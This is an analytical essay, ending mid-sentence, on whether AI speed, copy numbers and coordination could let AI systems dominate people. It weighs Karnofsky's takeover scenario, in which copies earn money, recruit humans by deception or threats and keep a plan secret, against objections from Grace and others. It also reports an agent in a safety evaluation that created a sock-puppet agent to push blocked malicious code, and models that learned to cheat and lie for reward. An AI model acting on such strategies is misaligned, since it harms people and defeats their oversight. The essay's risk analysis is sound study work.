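# Superhuman speed and coordination as sources of AI power over people

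## What speed, numbers and coordination mean, and how they differ from power

Most arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could come to dominate people start from a machine far cleverer than any human. Another argument is that AI systems could become more powerful than people even if each one reasons no better than a capable person, because software can run fast, anyone with enough hardware can copy it, and the copies may work together more closely than people do.

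*Artificial Intelligence* (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), a survey of philosophical arguments about catastrophic risk, treats "supercapability" and "supernumerosity" as separate arguments. Supercapability is great skill at the tasks that help in gaining power, such as developing weapons or profiting from the stock market. Supernumerosity means sheer numbers. Copying software is cheap, so the population of capable AIs could grow quickly, and if those AIs cooperated they might seize substantial power together. This second argument depends on cooperation, because a million systems running errands for a million different customers would have little collective power.

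### Weights, copies and agents

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the output is useful. The weights are stored in files. Loading them onto suitable chips starts a running copy, or instance, of the model, and loading them onto more chips starts more copies, each with everything the model learned in training. Compute limits how many copies can run. Compute is computing work, which engineers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication.

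An agent is a copy that does more than answer a question. It pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a programmer's command line. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an engineer at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Fable 5.2 an empty folder and the task of designing a prototype operating system. The model coordinated over 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days, and the resulting system starts up on a laptop. This is Anthropic's own account, and we can't tell from it how much speed, the number of subagents and a good division of labour each contributed to the result.

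### Bostrom's three forms

Speed, numbers and coordination can each occur without the others. A copy of an AI system has a speed advantage if it finishes a mental task sooner than a person would, at the same quality. Numbers means that more copies work at once. Coordination means that they share information, divide the work or keep to a common plan. A stadium crowd has numbers without much speed or coordination, and a string quartet coordinates very well with only four members and no unusual speed of thought.

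In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains them as follows. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing mind or group. It improves when it gains members or they are better organised. A quality superintelligence can do mental work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do things that other animals cannot.

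The question here leaves out Bostrom's quality form. Numbers and coordination both fall under his collective form, but separating them helps because money can buy more chips and copies without making the copies work together any better.

A group is not a substitute for one fast worker. In the summary's example, a person working at ten times normal speed looks up a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. A group needs a task that can be split into parts, loses time to communication, and cannot finish any part faster than its members can. The summary concludes that a fast mind should be able to do anything a comparable group could. It raises as a counterexample that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, but answers that one fast mind could try varied approaches in turn.

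Bostrom also expected each of the three forms to lead eventually to the others. For instance, a fast mind with a lot of time to think might design a better one. This is a conjecture, and the case for speed and numbers should not depend on it.

### Why chip speed is not thinking speed

The best-known numbers in this debate come from Bostrom's comparison of brains and electronics, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces from his book. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about 2 billion cycles, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels at 300 million metres a second. Signal speed also limits a system's size. If any two parts must exchange a signal and a reply within ten milliseconds, a biological brain can be at most about 60 centimetres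 across, while a machine with optical links can be about 1,500 kilometres across, about the size of a dwarf planet.

Bostrom also listed advantages in software. Operators could make as many exact copies of a program as their hardware can run. A "copy clan", his term for a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the disputes over purpose that slow human organisations. Its members could also share what each had learned by exchanging data, if they stored it in a compatible format. But the common goal is part of Bostrom's definition, and identical weights do not guarantee one, since two copies of the same model can work for opposite sides of a lawsuit.

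Later writers have kept the hardware comparison. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second. It supposes that matching one neural operation might take a thousand transistor operations. On those figures, the machine would still be at least ten thousand times faster than the brain.

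But faster ticks don't make thought faster by the same factor. The brain makes up for slow neurons by running billions of them at once; Bostrom himself pointed out that anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred steps in sequence. AI models, meanwhile, need many ticks to produce any output. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each new token requires a calculation that passes through many layers of weights. At 100 tokens a second, a chip running at 2 billion ticks a second goes through 20 million ticks per token. A neuron could fire twice in that time, so producing a single word uses up most of the chip's ten-million-fold lead.

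### How fast current models write

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, equates a million tokens with about 1,500 A4 pages. At about 500 words a page, a token is about three quarters of a word, which allows a rough comparison with people. The human figures below are round numbers for an adult working in English, and individuals vary widely.

| | Tokens per second | Words per minute |
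|---|---|---|
| Person typing | | about 40 |
| Person speaking | | about 150 |
| Person reading | | about 240 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 54 to 71 | 2,400 to 3,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 103 | 4,600 |
| Mercury 2 (July 2026) | 939 | 42,000 |

At its highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 produces text roughly 20 times as fast as people read, 30 times as fast as they speak and 100 times as fast as they type, based on the speed given in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis gave 54 tokens a second in early September and its Korean edition gave 71 that same month, so single readings deserve some caution.

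These ratios measure writing speed rather than the time taken to finish a task, so none of them is a speed advantage in the sense defined above. Claude Fable 5.2 takes nearly four minutes to begin its answer because it reasons first. It needs 44 minutes for an average task on Artificial Analysis's test of general capability, compared with a median of 13 minutes for comparable models. Working out its speed advantage would also require knowing how long a skilled person takes to do the same task to the same standard.

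Better answers also take longer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort settings for that model, which OpenAI has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. The model takes 3.1 minutes on a task and scores 43 on the index at the lowest setting, compared with 19.2 minutes and a score of 57 at the highest. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed Mercury 2 as the fastest model at generating text by a wide margin, but it was not among the four most capable.

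The blogger thezvi writes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that customers can run that model 2.5 times faster for twice the price. Whoever has more money can therefore run the model faster as well as run more copies of it.

People may also mistake speed for quality. O'Shei (2026), in *Gemini 4 Neon shows how speed skews arena scores*, reports another blogger's analysis of a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Google's Gemini 4 Neon ran at 127 tokens a second, against 46 for the related Gemini 4 Carbon. Across the leaderboard, writing speed influenced votes nearly as much as capability did, largely because voters often chose before the answers had finished. This is a second-hand report of one statistical model, but the mechanism is plausible.

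### The part of a task that does not speed up

Nearly every task contains something that faster thinking cannot hurry. Cells have to grow, a ship has to cross an ocean, an official has to sign. Computer engineers have a formula for this serial bottleneck, known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. Let the whole task take one unit of time at human speed, let *s* be the share that cannot be accelerated, and let *k* be the speed advantage on the rest. The stubborn share still takes *s*. The remainder shrinks from 1 − *s* to (1 − *s*)/*k*. Dividing the old time by the new gives

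speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*).

If a ten-day project includes two days of waiting for a laboratory result, the share of time spent waiting is *s* = 0.2. A system that thinks 100 times faster (*k* = 100) cuts the eight days of thought to less than two hours, but the two days of waiting remain, so the whole project goes only 4.8 times faster. Raising *k* to ten million, Bostrom's ratio for the hardware, increases the speed-up only to 5.0. Reducing *s* to 0.01 has a much larger effect, making the project 50 times faster with *k* still at 100.

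Physical action often causes delay. A program that decides 100 times faster than a human pilot does not make a drone fly 100 times faster. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a drone flying that fast would need 10,000 times as much.

The main objection to this line of argument is that a vast lead in processing need not give a vast lead in capability. The same objection applies to numbers. A thousand copies would wait as long as one copy for laboratory results, and even where work divides neatly, output may grow more slowly than the workforce, a relation researchers express with an exponent, λ. So an estimate of how many copies could run at once, such as the writer Holden Karnofsky's, is not enough to determine how much work they could do.

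The history of human science suggests, though the evidence is disputed, that adding researchers may not increase output. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter named PhilGoetz claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so by his count total output hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation, arguing that the scientific community cannot absorb or even notice most of what its members produce. Another commenter, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, thought the problems had become harder. Many laboratories could do the first graphene experiments, but a few years later a publishable result took extraordinary skill. PhilGoetz had not put his data online, so the size of the decline is uncertain. Its cause still matters for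 AI, because copies that coordinate well could escape a bottleneck in organisation but would face the same hard problems as everyone else.

Bostrom (2009) started from a quite different view, arguing in a short essay, *Superintelligence*, that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, and that brain power is arguably the chief factor limiting the pace of civilisation. In terms of the formula, he was assuming that *s* is small for most of what matters. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* goes further, claiming that small advantages in science, technology and planning have repeatedly let one human group dominate another, with the Spanish conquistadors as its example. The example is awkward because the conquest also depended heavily on smallpox and Indigenous allies. No single value of *s* can settle the dispute, because an order on an electronic exchange involves almost no waiting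 and a clinical trial involves a great deal.

### From capability to power

Power is the ability to bring about outcomes that others would resist, through force, wealth, office or persuasion. It differs from capability. A chess program beats every living grandmaster but controls nothing beyond the board, while an unintelligent heir to a throne may command an army. Capability gives power only if there is a route from the skill to the outcome, and four routes recur in the cases that writers on this subject discuss.

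Fast or numerous AI systems can earn money in markets or by selling their work, and spend it on compute to run more copies. They can also use persuasion to gain influence, which is the power to change what people believe, choose or do. Numbers help with persuasion because separate copies can hold separate conversations at the same time.

Replacing people with AI shifts power in a different way. Rulers and company heads depend on soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom can refuse an order. If AI systems can do those jobs, a leader no longer needs people who might refuse, and power goes to whoever directs those systems. Writers call the result power concentration when a few people or organisations gain control that was spread across many, and AI takeover when the AI systems themselves gain control that humans cannot win back.

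Lastly, Bales and colleagues note that people might voluntarily give AI systems significant power because the systems do useful work, as when a military lets AI control its drones. Speed adds another reason to do so, since work has to wait whenever a human must approve a step. Each approval that an organisation drops also makes *s* smaller, which reduces the delay that had limited the systems' speed advantage.

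## Karnofsky's calculation that copies of one AI could rival humanity in number

Holden Karnofsky estimated the size of a possible AI population in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity by outnumbering it and controlling more resources. He thinks superintelligent AI would be dangerous too, but he wants to show that the danger doesn't depend on it. By "defeat", he means that AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

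Karnofsky asks readers to assume that, for some strange reason, people keep designing AI systems that work together to overthrow humanity. He considers only whether those AIs would win, and leaves the question of why they might try to later essays. Someone who expects AIs to stay harmless can therefore accept his whole argument, which gives little indication of how likely a takeover is.

### Several hundred million copies

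Karnofsky takes his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which uses comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute an AI would need to do human intellectual work. He imagines one such AI arriving around 2036 that could do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Developing it would cost far more than running a copy, just as Microsoft spent far more developing Windows than one user spends running it.

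He assumes 10³⁰ FLOP for training and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for running one copy. Dividing the first by the second gives the running time that the same compute would buy:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year lasts about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10¹⁶ seconds is about 317 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of compute again to run about 317 million copies for a year each, which the essay gives as "several hundred million". Karnofsky puts this at over 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, over 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

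The result is a total amount of work, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on how many chips the developer has. If training took a year, the same chips could run 317 million copies at once. If it took only three months, the developer must have had four times as many chips, enough to run nearly 1.3 billion copies.

In Karnofsky's calculation, the more compute it takes to create human-level AI, the larger its first population will be, because the developer will already have the chips used to create it. He assumes that training takes about ten times the compute that Cotra's report expected to be available in 2036, and that running each copy takes about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Both assumptions raise the number of copies. He says that using the report's central estimates throughout would raise it further, though human-level AI would then arrive later.

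### Amodei's millions of fast copies

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave figures for a nearer date in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, which he says matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it had to wait for the physical world or other software. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

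The copies' speed makes up most of the difference between millions and hundreds of millions. A million copies working at 10 times human speed do as much thinking in a year as 10 million people, and at 100 times human speed they do as much as 100 million. Three million copies at 100 times human speed would roughly match Karnofsky's total, if his copies work at the pace of a person. This treats speed and numbers as interchangeable, though the earlier comparison of fast minds with groups suggested that the fast copies would, if anything, have the advantage.

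Amodei also poses a thought experiment about how a national security adviser should react if a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. The figure of 50 million is not a forecast. He writes that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but he gives this country only ten mental actions for each one of ours and doesn't explain the difference. Even at ten to one, the country would do as much thinking as 500 million people.

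Amodei's AIs are also much cleverer than Karnofsky's, and this difference matters more for the argument about speed and numbers. They surpass Nobel laureates in most fields, so his imagined country of AIs combines all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence. Even if it could dominate other countries, we wouldn't know whether the same number of ordinary minds could.

Current projects use far fewer copies. Anthropic's experiment with a prototype operating system used over 1,000 subagents, while Karnofsky's population is about 300,000 times as large. A company must run many more copies in total than it uses on one project, because every customer's request needs a running copy. But AI companies seldom publish that total, and most of those copies are working on unrelated tasks.

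### What happens if each copy costs more

Karnofsky wrote before reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer and use more compute the longer they reason. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from late 2024, cost roughly $3,000 per task at its most expensive setting. Some readers of the essay have objected that if the first human-level AI is that expensive to run, nobody could afford hundreds of millions of copies.

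Compute cost roughly a dollar per 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2021. A copy that runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second performs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, which costs $3.60 at that price. Suppose that a $3,000 task would have taken a skilled person an hour. The AI's work then costs about 830 times what Karnofsky assumed, and the population of copies falls from 317 million to about 380,000, far too few to rival humanity. If a person could have done the task in six minutes, the population falls to 38,000. The conversion is crude, because a price charged to customers may include profit, and chips have improved since 2021.

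The table shows how the result changes with each input. The first row is Karnofsky's own calculation. The second assumes that running a copy takes about as much compute as the central estimate in Cotra's report, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Compute for training (FLOP) | Compute for one copy (FLOP per second) | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
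| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁷ | 317,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁴ | 317,000 |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁷ | 317 |

Speed and the number of copies draw on the same computing power. A copy that thinks ten times faster performs at least ten times as many operations per second, so the same chips can run at most a tenth as many copies. Amodei's speeds therefore can't simply be multiplied by Karnofsky's numbers of copies.

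One reply to the objection is that long reasoning and large numbers of copies use the same supply of compute. A developer who runs an hour of compute-heavy reasoning could have run hundreds of copies that each use little compute, and would choose the reasoning only if it gave better results. Karnofsky allows for this in a footnote, saying that developers might run fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one. He expects total output to be at least as high as that of several hundred million human-like copies.

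Whether this reply works depends on which setting the AI needs to reach human level. If a cheap setting is enough, the developer can choose between many ordinary workers and fewer exceptional ones. If the AI needs the expensive setting, the cheap copies are worse than people, and there is no large population of human-level workers until costs fall. Costs may well fall quickly, particularly if the AIs themselves work on efficiency, but the large population would still arrive later, giving people longer to prepare.

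### From numbers to power

A large population of AIs doesn't control anything at first, so Karnofsky next considers how the copies could earn money. He supposes that each has the skills of an unusually well-paid person, such as a scientist, a software engineer or a trader who uses mathematical models. The copies use their earnings to buy or rent more hardware, which runs more copies, and the population could soon reach billions. They can also research how to use compute more efficiently, so that the same hardware runs more of them. He thinks they could end up with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

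This growth happens only if a copy earns more than it costs. At the 2021 price, running one of Karnofsky's copies for a year costs about $32,000, well below a software engineer's salary in a rich country. If a reasoning model cost 830 times as much to run, each copy would need to earn about $26 million a year to break even, and hardly any job pays that. The expense of reasoning models may therefore limit the population's growth even more than it limits the initial size. However, Karnofsky's scenario does require compute to become much cheaper, because at the 2021 price the training run alone would cost $10 trillion, about a tenth of the world's annual output at the time.

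Competition would also reduce the earnings, because hundreds of millions of new engineers starting work in the same year would lower the price of engineering. And a new drug or machine doesn't sell until somebody has tested it, built a factory and obtained regulatory approval. A company could borrow against promising designs while it waited, but the first year would still probably bring in much less than 317 million professional salaries.

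The next step is to gain human allies. People can own property, sign contracts and do physical work, so an AI with helpers can act in places where software can't. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could get people's help through promises, deception or threats, and that help from a political leader or a company head would be the most useful. Money makes recruitment easier, since many people will do a job for an employer they have never met.

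He also expects people to give AIs much of their power. Because AI is profitable, people would use it throughout the economy, including to make high-level decisions at companies and to operate robots and military drones. In his scenario, the AIs cause only scattered trouble during this period. He compares them to the people of a country before a revolution, who don't attack the government until they see a chance to win together.

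The final step, from having resources to defeating the world's armies, is the least detailed part of the essay. Karnofsky lists several possibilities, such as building an overwhelming amount of military equipment, and calls this part speculative. All of them require a very large number of copies to follow a plan and keep it secret. If each of 317 million copies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plan, about 317 would expose it. But the chances might not be independent, because copies with the same weights might behave very similarly. In that case, either almost all of them would keep the secret or almost none would. The essay assumes that the copies would cooperate, which leaves open whether real copies would share goals.

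### Bodies, warning signs and rival AIs

Karnofsky thinks we should worry if a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet, and so we should also worry about AIs in the same position. He makes this comparison because many people find it hard to see how software without a body could defeat an army. Amodei responds to the same doubt by arguing that AIs could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up the development of robots. He adds that plenty of people already act on behalf of others they have never physically met.

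That last observation is true, but those people usually act because someone pays them or has authority over them. A stranger on the internet with no money, reputation or legal standing can't get much done. The reply about bodies therefore depends on the earlier steps, where the AIs acquire money and allies.

People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for hostile AIs, but he doubts it would stop a population this large. He expects some warning signs but doesn't rely on them, because civil wars and revolutions have warning signs too, and people can still go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see an opportunity to coordinate.

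Another objection is that many companies and governments will have AI systems, and each could use its own to resist the others. Karnofsky calls this a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about new military technology, but he says it doesn't help if the AIs have more in common with one another than with their owners and are willing to cooperate against people. The relevant comparison is then between the total number and resources of AIs and those of humans.

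This reply is valid, but it depends on the essay's premise. Unless rivals' AIs cooperate, adding up all the copies in the world makes no more sense than adding up the soldiers of two countries at war. A rival government's AIs might be the best defence available.

Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who worked in investment banking and private equity, made a version of this objection in a November 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", although he expects AI to begin improving itself within a year. He believes that the number of players involved, and the need for somebody to pay for every data centre, will keep any one AI from taking control of the future.

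Someone has to pay for Karnofsky's growing population of copies, which limits its growth, especially while copies are expensive. This limit weakens if copies are profitable, because investors will then want to pay for as many as they can. It also does not apply to AIs that cooperate across companies, since the companies would already have paid for the hardware. Narayanan gives reasons to expect competition, which could make a takeover less likely, but these reasons do not come close to showing that its probability is zero.

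### Grace's counterarguments

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) looked for gaps in the usual argument that superhuman AI poses an existential risk ("x-risk") to humanity. One gap is the claim that, because humans dominate other species through greater intelligence, anything more intelligent will dominate humans. Grace thinks people are powerful mostly because they share discoveries, accumulate them over generations and coordinate in large numbers. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean.

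So we shouldn't expect a somewhat superhuman AI to match a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his time.

Grace's argument is persuasive against a single brilliant machine but much weaker against Karnofsky, because 317 million AI workers would be a society. Grace says that achievements on the scale of a society require an entity on that scale, and that her reasoning doesn't rule out great progress by a set of AIs that are together more capable than a large number of people. Her best guess is also that AI systems will be better than humans at coordinating and at extracting what humanity already knows. Her account of human success therefore somewhat supports the view that numbers and coordination matter more than individual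 brilliance.

Grace's point about ownership is harder for Karnofsky to answer. A person's power depends on rights and position, such as being a citizen, an employee or a president, and people may choose not to give AIs any of these. AIs probably won't be paid, since they will work without wages. If their owners keep the proceeds, AIs gain little from being productive, and she considers them severely disadvantaged compared with humans.

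By Grace's argument, Karnofsky's first step fails, and the later steps depend on it. The company that trained the AI would receive the income of hundreds of millions of workers, and the copies doing the work would have nothing unless they could divert it. But if the AIs are obedient, whoever owns them would still control both the money and the workforce, an extreme concentration of power that Grace's argument does not rule out.

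She also argues that human ability rises as tools improve. AIs will have to compete with people who use AI tools, and such people may be nearly as capable as an independent agent. An AI that made art in 2022 would have been much faster than an artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 with the latest software. She thinks the difference between agents and people with tools might be small for large, important tasks, where the few minutes spent operating a tool don't matter. It could be substantial in rapid interactions and fast-changing strategic situations, where better tools don't remove the AI's advantage because the person using them is still slow.

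Grace also expects distrust to hold AIs back. Employers can't verify what an AI values or how it will behave in every case, so they may prefer people, even at some disadvantage. This preference seems weak in programming, at least. Amodei reported in January 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he has met were handing over almost all of their coding to AI. He has a commercial interest in saying so, and engineers can test code before they use it, which isn't true of military advice.

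Some tasks leave little room to do better than people already do. No machine can beat a good human at noughts and crosses, and Grace doubts that AI could forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic. But she also lists tasks with plenty of room for improvement, including those where thinking time causes the delay and finishing twice as fast is twice as good.

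Finally, she observes that cleverer creatures don't always rule less clever ones. Elephants, for example, have not conquered gnats. This is good evidence against the idea that intelligence brings power, but it counts equally against numbers, since gnats vastly outnumber elephants and don't rule them. Karnofsky's argument depends on numbers combined with cooperation and human-level skill.

### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

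Four years after Karnofsky's essay, Paul Christiano said that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He said this in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026 in a personal capacity. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He now leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

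Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He has no quantitative model and calls any probability a subjective opinion. If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would consider the odds of takeover about even. He hopes the actual risk is much lower because he doesn't expect development to go quite that fast, but he thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic government responses.

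A month earlier, Christiano had made a narrower claim to reporters. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he said there was a real chance that within 6 to 18 months humanity would find it very hard to prevail against AI systems "if they wanted to" escape control or fight. This addresses the same question as Karnofsky but adds a timeframe. The lectures add the claim that AIs may try, because training rewards them for high scores and some have learned to get those scores by cheating and lying.

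His example, reported in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), comes from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent running Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete a challenge. When the software's maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable. The details are third-hand, from a press report of a talk about someone else's test. If they are right, two agents were enough for the AI to use numbers as a means of persuasion.

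Christiano's second lecture covered how a takeover could succeed, including through advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his estimate that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years the world could have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster.

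Speed and numbers help more with some items on his list than with others. Hacking and persuasion take place largely on computers, where many copies can work at the same time. But more copies can't produce more drones without factories and materials, and new weapons need testing. Christiano's AIs are also better than the best humans, as well as fast and numerous, so his scenario is closer to Amodei's country than to Karnofsky's workforce and doesn't show what AIs of ordinary ability could do.

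Much of Christiano's urgency comes from recent measurements, two of which appear in Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). On a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, AI systems completed under 2% acceptably a year ago and about 40% now. Christiano also said that AI made more progress in mathematics in October than the field had seen in the previous decade. He fears that AI research itself will accelerate in a similar way, with each improvement speeding up the next. He now puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about two thirds, up from one half two months earlier, though he describes the data behind this estimate as low-confidence. He said three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reached a similar conclusion after spending weeks at Anthropic examining private data, but could not publish the results.

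Christiano's forecasts have changed a lot. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview from before this acceleration, Dwarkesh Patel described Christiano's timelines for very advanced AI as relatively modest, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In a new interview with Patel after the lectures, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow, according to a summary by the blogger Zvi (2026), *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

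According to Infobae, the news site Gizmodo pointed out that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. "High risk" suggests higher odds than these, though 15% would be alarming for almost any other disaster. In the later interview he called the risk over the next year more like 10% than 1%. In ratio terms, 4% is also closer to 10% than to 1%, so his view may have changed less than his language. Gizmodo also noted that some AI safety organisations raise money and benefit from urgency, but thought it cynical to consider only that.

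Some sceptics, such as the Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan, reject the subject altogether. Two months before the lectures, he told Yascha Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that extinction by AI was a made-up risk, about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow, and that people believe in it mainly because of science fiction. Karnofsky, who had used a hostile planet as his own comparison, had already said he doesn't worry about aliens because there is no evidence of an invasion in millions of years. The lack of past invasions is no reason to worry less about a technology that companies are building now.

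Christiano argues that humanity might find it hard to recover if much more capable AIs repeated the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Zvi largely shares his concern but suspects that many people don't believe recovery would be hard. He lists ways such an incident could end better. The AIs might get their reward and have no further interest in control, they might hold back because of the consequences, or people might notice while the damage was still reversible.

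## Hinton's comparison of how people and copies of a model share knowledge

Karnofsky counted how many copies of a model a developer could run. How much those copies could achieve together depends partly on how well they share what they learn, and Geoffrey Hinton thinks software has an enormous advantage over people in sharing knowledge. Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, helped develop the methods used to train today's AI models and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said he became really nervous in early 2023, when it struck him that digital intelligence might be better than ours.

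### Learning separately and merging the results

Hinton (2023) starts his argument in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* by contrasting digital computers with analog ones. Digital chips need a lot of power and precise manufacturing, but any of them can run the same model in the same way. An analog machine could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own parts, but whatever it learned would work only on those parts and would be lost with them. Brains are like analog machines in this way, because the strengths of your neural connections suit your neurons and would be useless in anyone else's head.

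So people have to pass on knowledge indirectly. A teacher says something, and the student's brain adjusts its connections until the student could say something similar. Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process", and he attributes much of the slowness to language. In a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he estimated that a sentence carries roughly 100 bits, or about six bits a word. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

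Copies of a digital model don't need language for this, because each weight does the same job in every copy. They can pool their learning in three steps:

1. All the copies start with the same weights.
2. Each copy studies different data and works out how it would change each weight.
3. The copies exchange these changes, average them, and all apply the average.

For *N* copies that want to change a weight by Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on up to Δ*ₙ*, the rule is

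new weight = old weight + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ*ₙ*) / *N*.

At Queen's, Hinton described a thousand students who each take a different course and share weights as they go, so they all end up knowing the content of a thousand courses.

Developers already train large models in this way. If each copy takes one small step based on its own share of the data, the average of those steps is the step a single model would have taken after studying all the data. Thousands of chips can therefore process different parts of the internet in parallel and produce one model that has, in effect, learned from all of them. Hinton thinks this is why chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person.

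The Korean opinion article *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), published in OhmyNews, objects that copies may need opposite changes to the same weight. Averaging still gives an answer in such cases. If one copy's update would raise a weight by 0.04 and another's would lower it by 0.02, the weight rises by 0.01 in both. This suits the combined data, though it may not suit either copy's own data very well.

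A more serious difficulty is that averaging dilutes what a single copy learns. The article quotes Hinton comparing the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them learns. But if only one copy in 10,000 comes across a fact, the average contains a ten-thousandth of the change that copy would have made on its own. Larger training steps can make up for some of the loss, but the model will usually retain a rare fact only if the copies encounter it repeatedly.

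Averaging also requires models that have the same structure and have not become too different. Otherwise, developers can use distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a model that rates a picture 90% likely to be a dog, 6% a wolf and 2% a fox. A student model that learns all these probabilities also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like turtles. In Hinton's version, a language model gives its student 32,000 probabilities for each token, while a human teacher gives only the chosen word.

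### How large the advantage is

Hinton's estimates vary by a factor of about a thousand. According to University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, he said in June 2025 that copies share information "millions of times" more efficiently than people, and by the Queen's lecture he was saying billions. The size of the model he imagines explains some of the difference. In another talk, summarised by Stellar Moments, he compared an exchange of a billion bits with a sentence of 100 bits, a ratio of ten million. In a podcast interview of June 2026, quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he supposed that the copies had a trillion connections and exchanged on the order of a trillion bits, which is ten billion times the 100 bits in the sentence.

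These ratios ignore how long each exchange takes, so we need a figure for speech to compare rates. Coupé, Oh, Dediu and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, measured 17 languages and found that speakers convey about 39 bits a second on average. The rates are similar across languages because those that pack more information into each syllable tend to be spoken more slowly.

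Suppose that a model has a trillion weights and stores each one in 8 bits, making 8 × 10¹² bits in all. Reading them aloud at the rate of ordinary speech would take

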